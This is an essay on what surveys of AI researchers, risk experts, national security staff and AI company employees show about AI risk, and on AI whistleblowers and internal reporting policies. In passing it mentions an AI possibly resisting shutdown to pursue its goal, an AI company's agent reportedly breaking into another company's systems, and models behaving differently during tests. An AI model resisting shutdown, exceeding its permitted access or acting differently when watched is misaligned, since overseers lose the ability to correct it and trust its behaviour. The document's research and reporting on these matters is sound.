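AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers to get their probability estimates. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, who had published at major AI conferences or in journals. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, found that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

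Both results can be true. Someone might see a 10% chance that AI ends in catastrophe and be almost certain that criminals will use it for fraud. If asked for only one worry, that person could honestly say "fraud", and the answer would leave out their concern about catastrophe. Dearborn and Simon's study of managers had the same limitation.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special insight into the future. This is reasonable, because writing a paper on image recognition doesn't qualify anyone to forecast human extinction. But their own result shows only that few researchers put extinction first, not that researchers consider it unlikely.

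Researchers can be positive about AI while seeing serious dangers in it. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Yet both groups had the same top three harms when choosing from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

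### What chance specialists give to catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. 214 people completed all three rounds.

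The panel consisted of people who already worked on AI risk and had either two years or more in a relevant role or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team sent 826 trackable invitations, which led to 163 completed surveys. Other participants joined through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominated themselves may be more worried than other experts.

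For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Both estimates fell to about 12% when the experts assumed that organisations and governments would make practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

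"Catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or any of several other kinds of harm. A cyberattack could cost over $100 billion without killing anyone, so these figures are weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of specialists ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists may rate a risk highly either because they know more about it or because they spend so much time thinking about it. But this doesn't seem to be a general rule. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity among the experts who rated it, but eighth when the whole panel chose their top three concerns. The two questions measured slightly different things, so this is only a hint that specialists sometimes worry less than their colleagues.

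The 25% figure comes from a survey of people attending a summit for leaders and prominent thinkers on AI safety and existential risk. In February 2026, 59 attendees answered and allowed the organisers to publish their responses. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

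Selection may explain much of this high average, since people who think the risk is tiny rarely choose to work on preventing it. The question was also open to interpretation. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not think would necessarily make the future bad.

Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted more resources to go towards preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the leaders leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The question was about what the field neglects, so someone could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger but think that enough people already work on it. Some respondents had also read essays about AI-enabled power grabs before they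 answered.

### The view from national security

People who work in national security tend to think of AI as something an enemy might use. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 practitioners and experts, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. The median respondent had ten years of government experience, and over 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

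When respondents ranked the main threats from advanced AI to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three. Automated disinformation came next (51%), followed by security weaknesses in AI systems and people gradually handing over control to AI (39% each).

Misuse also came first among the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, and weapons and cyberattacks were the most common top concern on Saeri and colleagues' panel. These three groups therefore agree that people using AI to do harm is a leading danger, but they may have different people in mind. O'Donovan and colleagues' misuse topic covered harm by criminals and members of the public, while the national security respondents were concerned that adversaries could erode America's technological lead. The percentages aren't comparable, because respondents named a single worry in one survey and three from different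 lists in the others.

The practitioners also took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

Many of them must think that AI could escape human control without causing a global disaster. 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more, but only one in four put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 that high. If the same people answered both questions, at least 62% gave a chance of 10% or more to AI operating outside human control but not to a catastrophe.

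Even so, 61% of those who answered both relevant questions thought the risk of catastrophe was at or above the level they found acceptable. A person could consider a 2% chance of catastrophe far too high, so a low estimate doesn't imply a relaxed attitude, and surveys that collect only probabilities don't show whether respondents find the risk acceptable.

The survey's timing and funding may have affected its results. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey opened just after the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. It closed on 15 July, shortly before news that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be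 built safely.

Mauro also reports that Melissa Hopkins, who works on emerging technology at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was surprised by how much the respondents agreed that AI raises the risk of biological weapons. Hopkins had found less agreement in conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Security staff may know more about attackers, and biologists more about how hard it is to make a weapon. But the comparison rests on Hopkins's impression of some conversations, and nobody asked both groups the same questions.

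### What people inside AI companies think

Working in industry seems to make little difference to whether AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry. Karanam reports that the share who did, 3%, was consistent between industry and academia. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to worry about hype (7% against 4%) and to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were less likely to worry about the environment (0% against 2%).

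Researchers' beliefs about the future of AI seemed to matter more to what worried them than where they worked. About 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%. The survey can't show whether these beliefs led to the worries or the other way round. Its "industry" category covers everyone from researchers at frontier AI companies to people improving parcel deliveries.

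The survey with the most respondents from a frontier AI company is *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compared Anthropic's staff with US adults and asked mainly about subjects other than AI risk. According to a Korean summary of the work, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

The staff expected much faster progress. 91% of them expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

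The key findings cover AI's abilities, productivity and employment, but not catastrophe. Unemployment is the closest to a risk. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ less in their theories about the labour market than in their experience of what AI can do.

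Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a task by at least three-quarters, compared with 26% of US adults. This difference fits the idea that people's daily work affects what they expect, although people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to Anthropic.

An open letter from the summer of 2026 also suggests that many people inside frontier AI companies worry about losing control of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at these companies signed its warning that AI's abilities might soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Unlike a survey, though, a letter leaves out colleagues who don't sign because they disagree or fear for their careers.

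### Which jobs are missing

The table compares the surveys. The dates are when people answered.

| Survey | Who was invited | Answers | Jobs or employers | Main result on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at major AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | AI researchers | 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI papers | 4,260 | 77% at universities or research organisations | 3% worried most about existential risk |
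| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Specialists in AI risk | 272 | 102 at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government, 9 at frontier AI companies | 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | People attending a summit on existential risk | 59 published | Leaders and prominent thinkers in the field | Median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
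| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, April to July 2026 | National security practitioners and experts | 111 | 87% current or former US government | Median 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years |
| Sacher and colleagues, August 2026 | Anthropic staff and US adults | 1,334 staff, 10,980 adults | Staff of one frontier AI company | No key finding on catastrophe; people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected more unemployment |

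Academic authors and people who study AI risk or work on AI policy are well represented in these surveys. Product managers, company security staff, executives, lawyers and the workers who label and check training data are hard to find. Some of them probably answered Sacher and colleagues' survey, but the key findings combine Anthropic's staff into a single group.

How researchers recruited people explains much of this. A list of authors leaves out most people whose jobs don't involve writing papers, and it may miss researchers whose employers keep their work secret. Saeri and colleagues' entry requirements would exclude a product manager who had spent ten years launching AI products but had never worked on risk. Those requirements make sense for a panel of risk experts, but the panel's answers can't show what the product manager would have noticed.

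The panel also held the developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern AI, such as governments and regulators, most responsible for reducing AI's risks, but few of its members came from either group. Of the 227 experts whose employers appear in the breakdown, nine worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government. The panel may well be right, but people inside those organisations might have described limits on their power that outsiders don't see. They might also have played down their own responsibility, as some of IBM's developers seemed to.

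O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the theory that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. This conclusion is hard to assess because they compared researchers mainly with the public. The people one step removed presumably include the executives and product managers who rely on researchers' work, and the survey wasn't designed to reach them.

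None of these surveys clearly compares risk views by job. O'Donovan and colleagues come closest, reporting some results for universities, firms and the public sector. Saeri and colleagues count their experts by employer, but their supplementary material lists no results by employer. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report only combined answers, to protect confidentiality.

Breaking down the existing answers wouldn't tell us much about very small groups. For example, if four of the nine experts at frontier AI companies had chosen cyberattacks as a top concern, the true share among risk experts at such companies could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%, even if the nine were a random sample. Anthropic has a much better opportunity. With 1,334 respondents, it could ask its staff about catastrophic risks and publish the answers by job without identifying anyone in the larger groups.

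## How much does a survey's answer depend on which jobs it sampled?

The mix of jobs in a survey can push its headline result from one side of the scale to the other, but only on questions where people in different jobs disagree. Readers can rarely check this, because few surveys of AI practitioners publish their results by job. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did publish separate averages for AI safety researchers, academics and people in industry, so we can recalculate the results for other mixes. (P(doom) is a nickname for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

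Field emailed about 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 100 were PhD students. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

### The same answers with a different mix of jobs

One statement was that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. To find the average for any mix of jobs, multiply each group's average by its share of the sample and add up the results. With 10% safety researchers, 70% academics and 20% industry staff, that gives

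(0.10 × 1.57) + (0.70 × 3.27) + (0.20 × 3.57) ≈ 3.16

This mix is close to the one Field actually had, and the real overall average was 3.13. With 50% safety researchers and 25% from each of the other groups, the result is

(0.50 × 1.57) + (0.25 × 3.27) + (0.25 × 3.57) ≈ 2.50

On balance, respondents in the first sample lean slightly towards thinking the risks are overstated, and those in the second lean the other way, although nobody has changed their mind.

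Almost all of the change comes from the share of safety researchers. If the other two groups keep the same ratio as in the first mix, the average drops below the midpoint once safety researchers exceed about 19% of the sample. Replacing every academic with someone from industry would raise the academics' part of the average by only 0.30 points, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

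The averages for some of Field's other statements depend much less on the mix of jobs. The last two columns show the average for each of the mixes above, with safety researchers first, then academics, then industry staff.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | 10/70/20 | 50/25/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 3.16 | 2.50 |
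| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.72 | 2.05 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 3.98 | 4.27 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.19 | 2.11 |

The average for the last statement hardly changes, because all three groups disagreed with it. Industry staff disagreed most, even though they were the most inclined to think catastrophic risks are overstated.

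The statements a survey asks about can affect its results as much as the people it samples. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone responded to both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. The same survey could therefore be used to portray AI experts as either relaxed or worried.

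There is also good evidence that the job mix sometimes makes little difference. In *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts of AI progress by computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. Of 408 pairwise comparisons between groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when about 20 would be expected by chance alone. The experts' fields of work didn't explain their wide disagreements.

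Those questions were about how fast AI will advance, though, and the groups did not include safety researchers. Each group had roughly 70 to 120 people, so modest differences could have gone undetected. Still, the job mix is probably less of a concern in a survey about AI progress than in one about AI risk.

### How much can seven people tell us?

Field doesn't state how many safety researchers are behind the 1.57, but judging from the averages, it was probably seven. If seven people each give a whole number from 1 to 5, their average must be a multiple of one seventh, and all nine of the safety researchers' averages are (for example, 1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7). Fourteen people could produce the same averages, but only if all nine of their totals were even, which would happen by chance about one time in 500.

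The same method suggests about 14 industry staff and 55 academics. Even with the people who chose "other" as their job, the total is well short of the 111 respondents. Field's published percentages for each job also fit a total of 86 people but not 111, so about a quarter of the respondents may not have given their job. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

An average from seven people is imprecise. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 across the whole sample. If the safety researchers varied as much as everyone else, the standard error of their average is roughly

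1.19 ÷ √7 ≈ 0.45

The true average for safety researchers like these could then plausibly be anywhere from 1, the bottom of the scale, to about 2.5. That range may be too wide, since answers that average 1.57 have to cluster near the bottom.

Allowing for chance in all three groups, the plausible range for the average is about 2.9 to 3.4 for the first mix and about 2.0 to 3.0 for the second. The second average is therefore probably below the midpoint, while the first could be on either side of it. The drop of 0.67 between them is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

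Reweighting also gives a few people a lot of influence. In the second mix, each safety researcher counts about 16 times as much as each academic. If one of the seven safety researchers had answered 4 instead of 1, the overall average would have risen from 2.50 to 2.71.

Recruitment may be a bigger problem than chance, because most of the safety researchers came from one programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, where Field carried out the survey. A fellowship on AI safety is likely to select strongly for people who already think the subject matters. Someone who has spent ten years testing products for safety at a large company might answer quite differently.

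Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and suggests that splitting the results by job partly deals with this. Splitting the results helps if the sample has too many safety researchers, but not if the academics who replied were more interested in safety than those who didn't.

### Do concerned people know more?

It would make sense to give safety researchers' answers extra weight if they worry more because they understand the risk better, but not if it's because only worried people take the job.

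Field asked respondents how familiar they were with several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract gives the impression that even fewer people recognised the term, by saying that only 21% had heard of it. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

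People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

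Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research, which is plausible. For example, one argument is that an AI might resist being switched off because it can't achieve its goal while it's off. Someone who has never come across this argument has less reason to doubt that an off switch would work.

But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their concern may have come before their familiarity with its terms. The correlation also covers people in every job. Safety researchers know these terms from work and rarely think the risks are overstated, so they could produce much of the correlation even if familiarity made no difference among academics. And knowing a field's vocabulary doesn't show that the field is right. For example, people who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely than average to believe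 in astrology. AI safety has much better evidence behind it than astrology does, but the case for it has to rest on that evidence rather than on the correlation.

Which group seems knowledgeable also depends on what the survey asks about. Safety researchers were less familiar than the other groups with some standard machine learning ideas, such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling how variables depend on each other. If a survey had tested only those ideas, safety researchers, the most worried group, would have looked the least informed.

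AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey found a similar link. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a topic presumably improves people's predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are concerned.

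The same preprint contains a more dramatic comparison, which is unreliable because its figures contradict each other. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But it also gives the first group's median answer to that question as 5%, and the median would have to be above 10% if the 71% figure were correct.

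Selection can also make a group less worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard talk, notes that career choice could bias AI researchers towards low estimates of the danger. Someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe may decide not to build it. Scientists' judgements of chemicals and nuclear power also differed by employer, and there too it is unclear whether the job or the choice of job was responsible.

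An experiment can separate these explanations better than a correlation, and Field's survey included a small one. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about dangerous technology:

- a piece by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on why a machine may do what we ask for instead of what we want
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, the technologist Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies
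- an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future of AI

The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI that didn't mention existential risk.

Respondents found Russell's piece the most convincing of the four texts, though all four had similar effects. They became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant. Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews are stable and hard to change.

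If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, we might expect a good explanation to reduce it, so the result slightly supports selection. But the reading took less than five minutes, which is too short to become familiar with a field. The 87 people were also split across four texts, leaving only about 22 readers per text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small would reliably detect only a gap of about one point or more on the five-point scale, though comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive. A better test would randomly assign half of a group of academics to a course on AI safety lasting several weeks, then survey everyone at the end.

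### Who was invited, and who replied

A survey's results can depend heavily on who is invited to take it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that Grace and colleagues' choice of conferences left out FAccT and AIES, which cover AI and ethics. Researchers who study unfair hiring tools might have had different concerns from people who build image recognition systems.

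People who ignore a survey invitation may do so for reasons connected to their views. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by offering $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organisers concede that safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but argue that there were too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

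When they counted only people who had thought little or very little about the topic, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. This is a strong check because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey to promote their views on it.

Changing the mix of jobs in a survey could move its average answer a lot but its median hardly at all. Suppose a tenth of respondents had a particular interest and all of them answered above the median. Removing them would only lower the median to what had been the 45th percentile. Extreme answers affect the average more. The average answer to one version of the extinction question was 16%, far above the median of 5%, because some people gave very high numbers.

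Other researchers correct for uneven response after the survey. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had data on everyone contacted, including their field, publications, citations, academic age and previous work with AI. The survey team could therefore estimate how likely each kind of researcher was to reply and give more weight to replies from those less likely to respond. For example, if one in 20 researchers of a certain kind replies, each reply counts for 20 people. An AI company could do the same with its own staff, since it knows everyone's job.

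This correction assumes that researchers who are alike on paper have similar views whether or not they reply, which is clearly not always true. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey that appeared online in 2025, saying, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." The survey's organisers sent personal emails to 28 of the people who hadn't replied, pressing them to answer. Three did, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average respondent in their group. Their answers give no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but the 25 who still hadn't answered may have included the firmest sceptics.

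### Which weights are right?

The right mix of jobs in a survey depends on what the reader wants to know, so no single reweighting suits every question. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) shows how a standard correction can backfire. Surveys usually weight their respondents to match the general adult population, but everyone in this one used AI, so that weighting would have tilted the sample towards the profile of people who don't use it, which would have added bias.

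For AI risk, at least three kinds of weights make sense.

Weighting answers by the number of people in each job shows what the typical person in the field thinks. If 2% of people in AI were safety researchers and the rest were split evenly between universities and industry, the average in Field's survey would be 3.38, on the side of thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated. A company that wants to know how its staff would react to a strict new safety rule should weight the answers by the number of its own staff in each job.

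An estimate of how large the risk is should depend more on each group's knowledge than on its size. Giving safety researchers 60% of the weight and the other groups 20% each would lower the average to 2.31. But it is hard to decide who knows most, because judging a catastrophic risk may require knowledge of how models fail, how attackers behave and how quickly a company can respond, and no single job covers all three. If safety researchers are more worried because worried people are more likely to take the job, giving them extra weight also gives extra weight to that selection effect.

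Track records offer a way around this for some questions, though nobody can build one up on human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel makes predictions that people can later check to see whose were most accurate.

A forecast of what AI companies will do should give the most weight to people with the power to act. Giving industry staff 80% of the weight and the other groups 10% each produces an average of 3.34, but that figure is a poor guide because Field's industry category was for engineers and researchers, and executives have the last word on a release. Weighting can't fix this, because a survey without executives, product managers or lawyers has no answers from them to weight.

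These weights are only illustrations, and people may reasonably choose others. It's better for a survey to publish each group's results and number of respondents than to report a single figure based on one set of weights. Answers also often vary more among people in the same job than the average answers vary between jobs.

### Lists and open questions

The format of a question can change a survey's result even more than the mix of jobs sampled. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern each of 11 worrying scenarios deserved, and 86% answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. When O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked AI researchers to describe their single biggest worry, 8.8% named misinformation.

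The two surveys reached different people in different years, but the difference in format probably explains most of the gap. Similarly, managers seemed less narrow when researchers encouraged them to name more problems.

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey allows a fairer comparison because it used both a list and an open question. Researchers choosing from the list put the use of data without consent among the top three harms, but in the open question only 4.0% named privacy and 1.1% named problems with training data. Many researchers evidently agree that misusing data is harmful when prompted, but few think of it first.

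A list of risks can hide differences between jobs by reminding everyone of the same risks. An open question can exaggerate those differences if people use different words for the same risk. A survey could ask people to write down every risk they can think of, then show them a list to rate. Comparing the two sets of answers by job would help separate risks people fail to notice from risks they notice but consider minor.

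### A checklist for reading a survey

- **Find the invitation list.** Write down which jobs it left out, and don't apply the results to them.
- **Look for the number of people in each job.** A survey of thousands may include only a handful of safety researchers or executives.
- **Recalculate the headline with a different mix.** If the survey gives results by job, this takes a minute. If it doesn't, treat small differences between surveys as unexplained.
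- **Check how the survey dealt with people who didn't reply.** A vague invitation, payment, follow-up emails and reweighting all help.
- **See whether the result holds among people with little prior interest in the topic.**
- **Read the exact question.** Note whether people chose from a list, and how many answers they could give.
- **Decide what you want to know before choosing weights.** What staff think, how large a risk is and what companies will do are different questions.

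## What do staff of AI companies report, and who is protected when they do?

Safety staff are prominent among the people who have publicly resigned from frontier AI companies, but people in many other jobs have raised concerns, including researchers who train models and workers who label data. California law gives special protection only to employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of serious AI incidents, so an engineer and a safety researcher who report the same danger may have different rights. Researchers have published reporting rates by job for hospitals, but nobody appears to have done so for AI companies, so the evidence consists of individual cases, company policies and laws.

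### Who has spoken out

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI companies. It has described six named whistleblowers and 16 cases in which people spoke to journalists anonymously. Its summary leaves out most of the six people's jobs, but press coverage at the time reported them.

| Person | Employer | Job | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
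| Timnit Gebru | Google | Co-leader of the AI ethics team | Executives blocking a paper on AI's risks |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Product manager working on misinformation | Products that the company knew were harmful |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Software engineering manager | An image generator that made violent and sexualised pictures |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Governance researcher | AI risk, and agreements that silenced former staff |
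| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Service technician | Vehicle safety |
| Jack Poulson | Google | Research scientist | A censored search engine for China |

Only Gebru and Kokotajlo clearly had the job of thinking about harm from AI, though Haugen did too if work on misinformation counts. Jones didn't work on the image generator and found the problem while testing it in his spare time.

These six cases can't show how often people in each job speak out. AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70, and all six named cases led to some change at the company, so people whose warnings achieved nothing are probably missing.

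The anonymous cases are even harder to sort by job. AIWI's summary describes five of the 16 and clearly identifies the informants' job in only one. In that case, more than 30 current and former xAI annotation workers said that the company's Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material. Anonymous informants have good reason to hide their job, since a job title can identify someone on a small team.

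In June 2024, a narrower group of thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. The seven signatories AIWI names were all researchers or research engineers. Their titles don't show who worked on safety, but at least one, William Saunders, had belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people.

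Safety staff were also prominent among the departures of 2026. In February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the same week. In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and published an essay criticising its reliance on trial and error, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

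But the resignation that drew the most attention came from Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train models and did not have a safety job. He left Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that two safety leaders still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported some of what he said. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, did not have a safety job either. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes a post he wrote hours before Coxon's announcement, wondering whether AI was moving too fast.

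### Why safety staff stand out

Even if safety staff account for only half of the public cases, they speak out at a much higher rate than their colleagues. Suppose a company has 300 safety staff and 4,200 other employees, and three people from each group go public. The rate is then 14 times as high among safety staff.

Safety staff may simply see more of the risks. In April 2025, insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days, and had sometimes tested earlier versions than the ones it released. People close to the testing would have noticed this first, while a product manager might have known only that the tests had finished on time.

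But many people outside safety teams also seem worried. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July 2026 open letter about the pace of AI development, according to Nolan. If Olson's guess that safety staff would fill a single plane is roughly right, most of the signatories must have had other jobs, although Olson may not have been counting all the same companies. Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much less risky than resigning alone, so the letter is probably a better measure than resignations of how widespread the concern is.

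Marks wrote that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The pattern is the opposite in hospitals, where managers rate safety more positively than nurses do. Marks's claim is one person's impression, though, and senior staff may just feel freer to tell a safety leader what they think.

The risk of losing money or work could explain much of the silence. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares, 85% of his family's net worth, by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI says he still can't find work. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which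 she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and colleagues may decide for themselves whether it was.

How much people lose by going public probably depends on their job. A safety researcher who goes public may become more attractive to a university or a nonprofit that works on AI risk. A product manager has fewer potential employers who would admire the decision, and a company lawyer has professional duties of confidentiality. So the lack of lawyers among the public cases is weak evidence of what lawyers notice.

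Journalists and politicians also affect which cases become well known. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the posts helped prompt Senate talks about an AI safety bill. A compliance officer who quit over poor record-keeping would probably not get the same response. When senators held a hearing on AI in September 2024, the four witnesses were a former OpenAI board member, two people who had worked on ethics or responsible AI at Google and Meta, and Saunders.

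The public cases can't show how much each explanation contributes. But the July letter, Jones's spare-time testing and the xAI annotation workers suggest that safety staff make up a smaller share of the people who notice dangers than of the people who go public about them.

A survey could help to settle this. AIWI has invited employees of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to answer questions anonymously on topics such as what concerns staff could raise and what stops them from speaking up. It promised a report but doesn't appear to have published one. All the questions are optional, so a report might contain little about job roles if worried respondents leave out details that could identify them.

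### Where a concern goes inside a company

Most people try to raise a concern internally first. All six of AIWI's named whistleblowers did, as did three-quarters of award recipients in the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme, according to its 2021 report. What happens next depends partly on the job of the person they tell.

OpenAI and xAI gave very different answers about their policies in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety.

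| Question | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who inside the company can receive a report? | The board, compliance, legal or human resources staff | Human resources staff |
| Can investigations start without management's approval? | Yes | No |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes | No |
| Does the policy cover safety concerns that break no rule? | Yes | Yes |
| Whom does it protect from retaliation? | Current employees and contractors | Current employees |
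| What AI expertise can investigators use? | The company's own experts, in confidence | None listed |
| Are there deadlines for replying? | No | No |

OpenAI also accepts reports through a third party, and its investigators can hire outside experts without approval. At xAI, an engineer who notices that a model behaves differently during tests would have to explain this to human resources staff, with no guaranteed technical help. Even if the engineer recognises the hazard, the report could fail because the recipient can't judge the risk.

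Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. This is a serious conflict of interest, because the lawyers represent the company, not the person reporting. Lawyers may also recognise a broken contract more readily than a dangerous model. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered this criticism directly. Its survey answers partly address it, since staff can go to the board or an outside party instead, but the legal team still shares responsibility for the process. OpenAI had updated its policy by July 2026, according to The Information, so some of these details may have changed.

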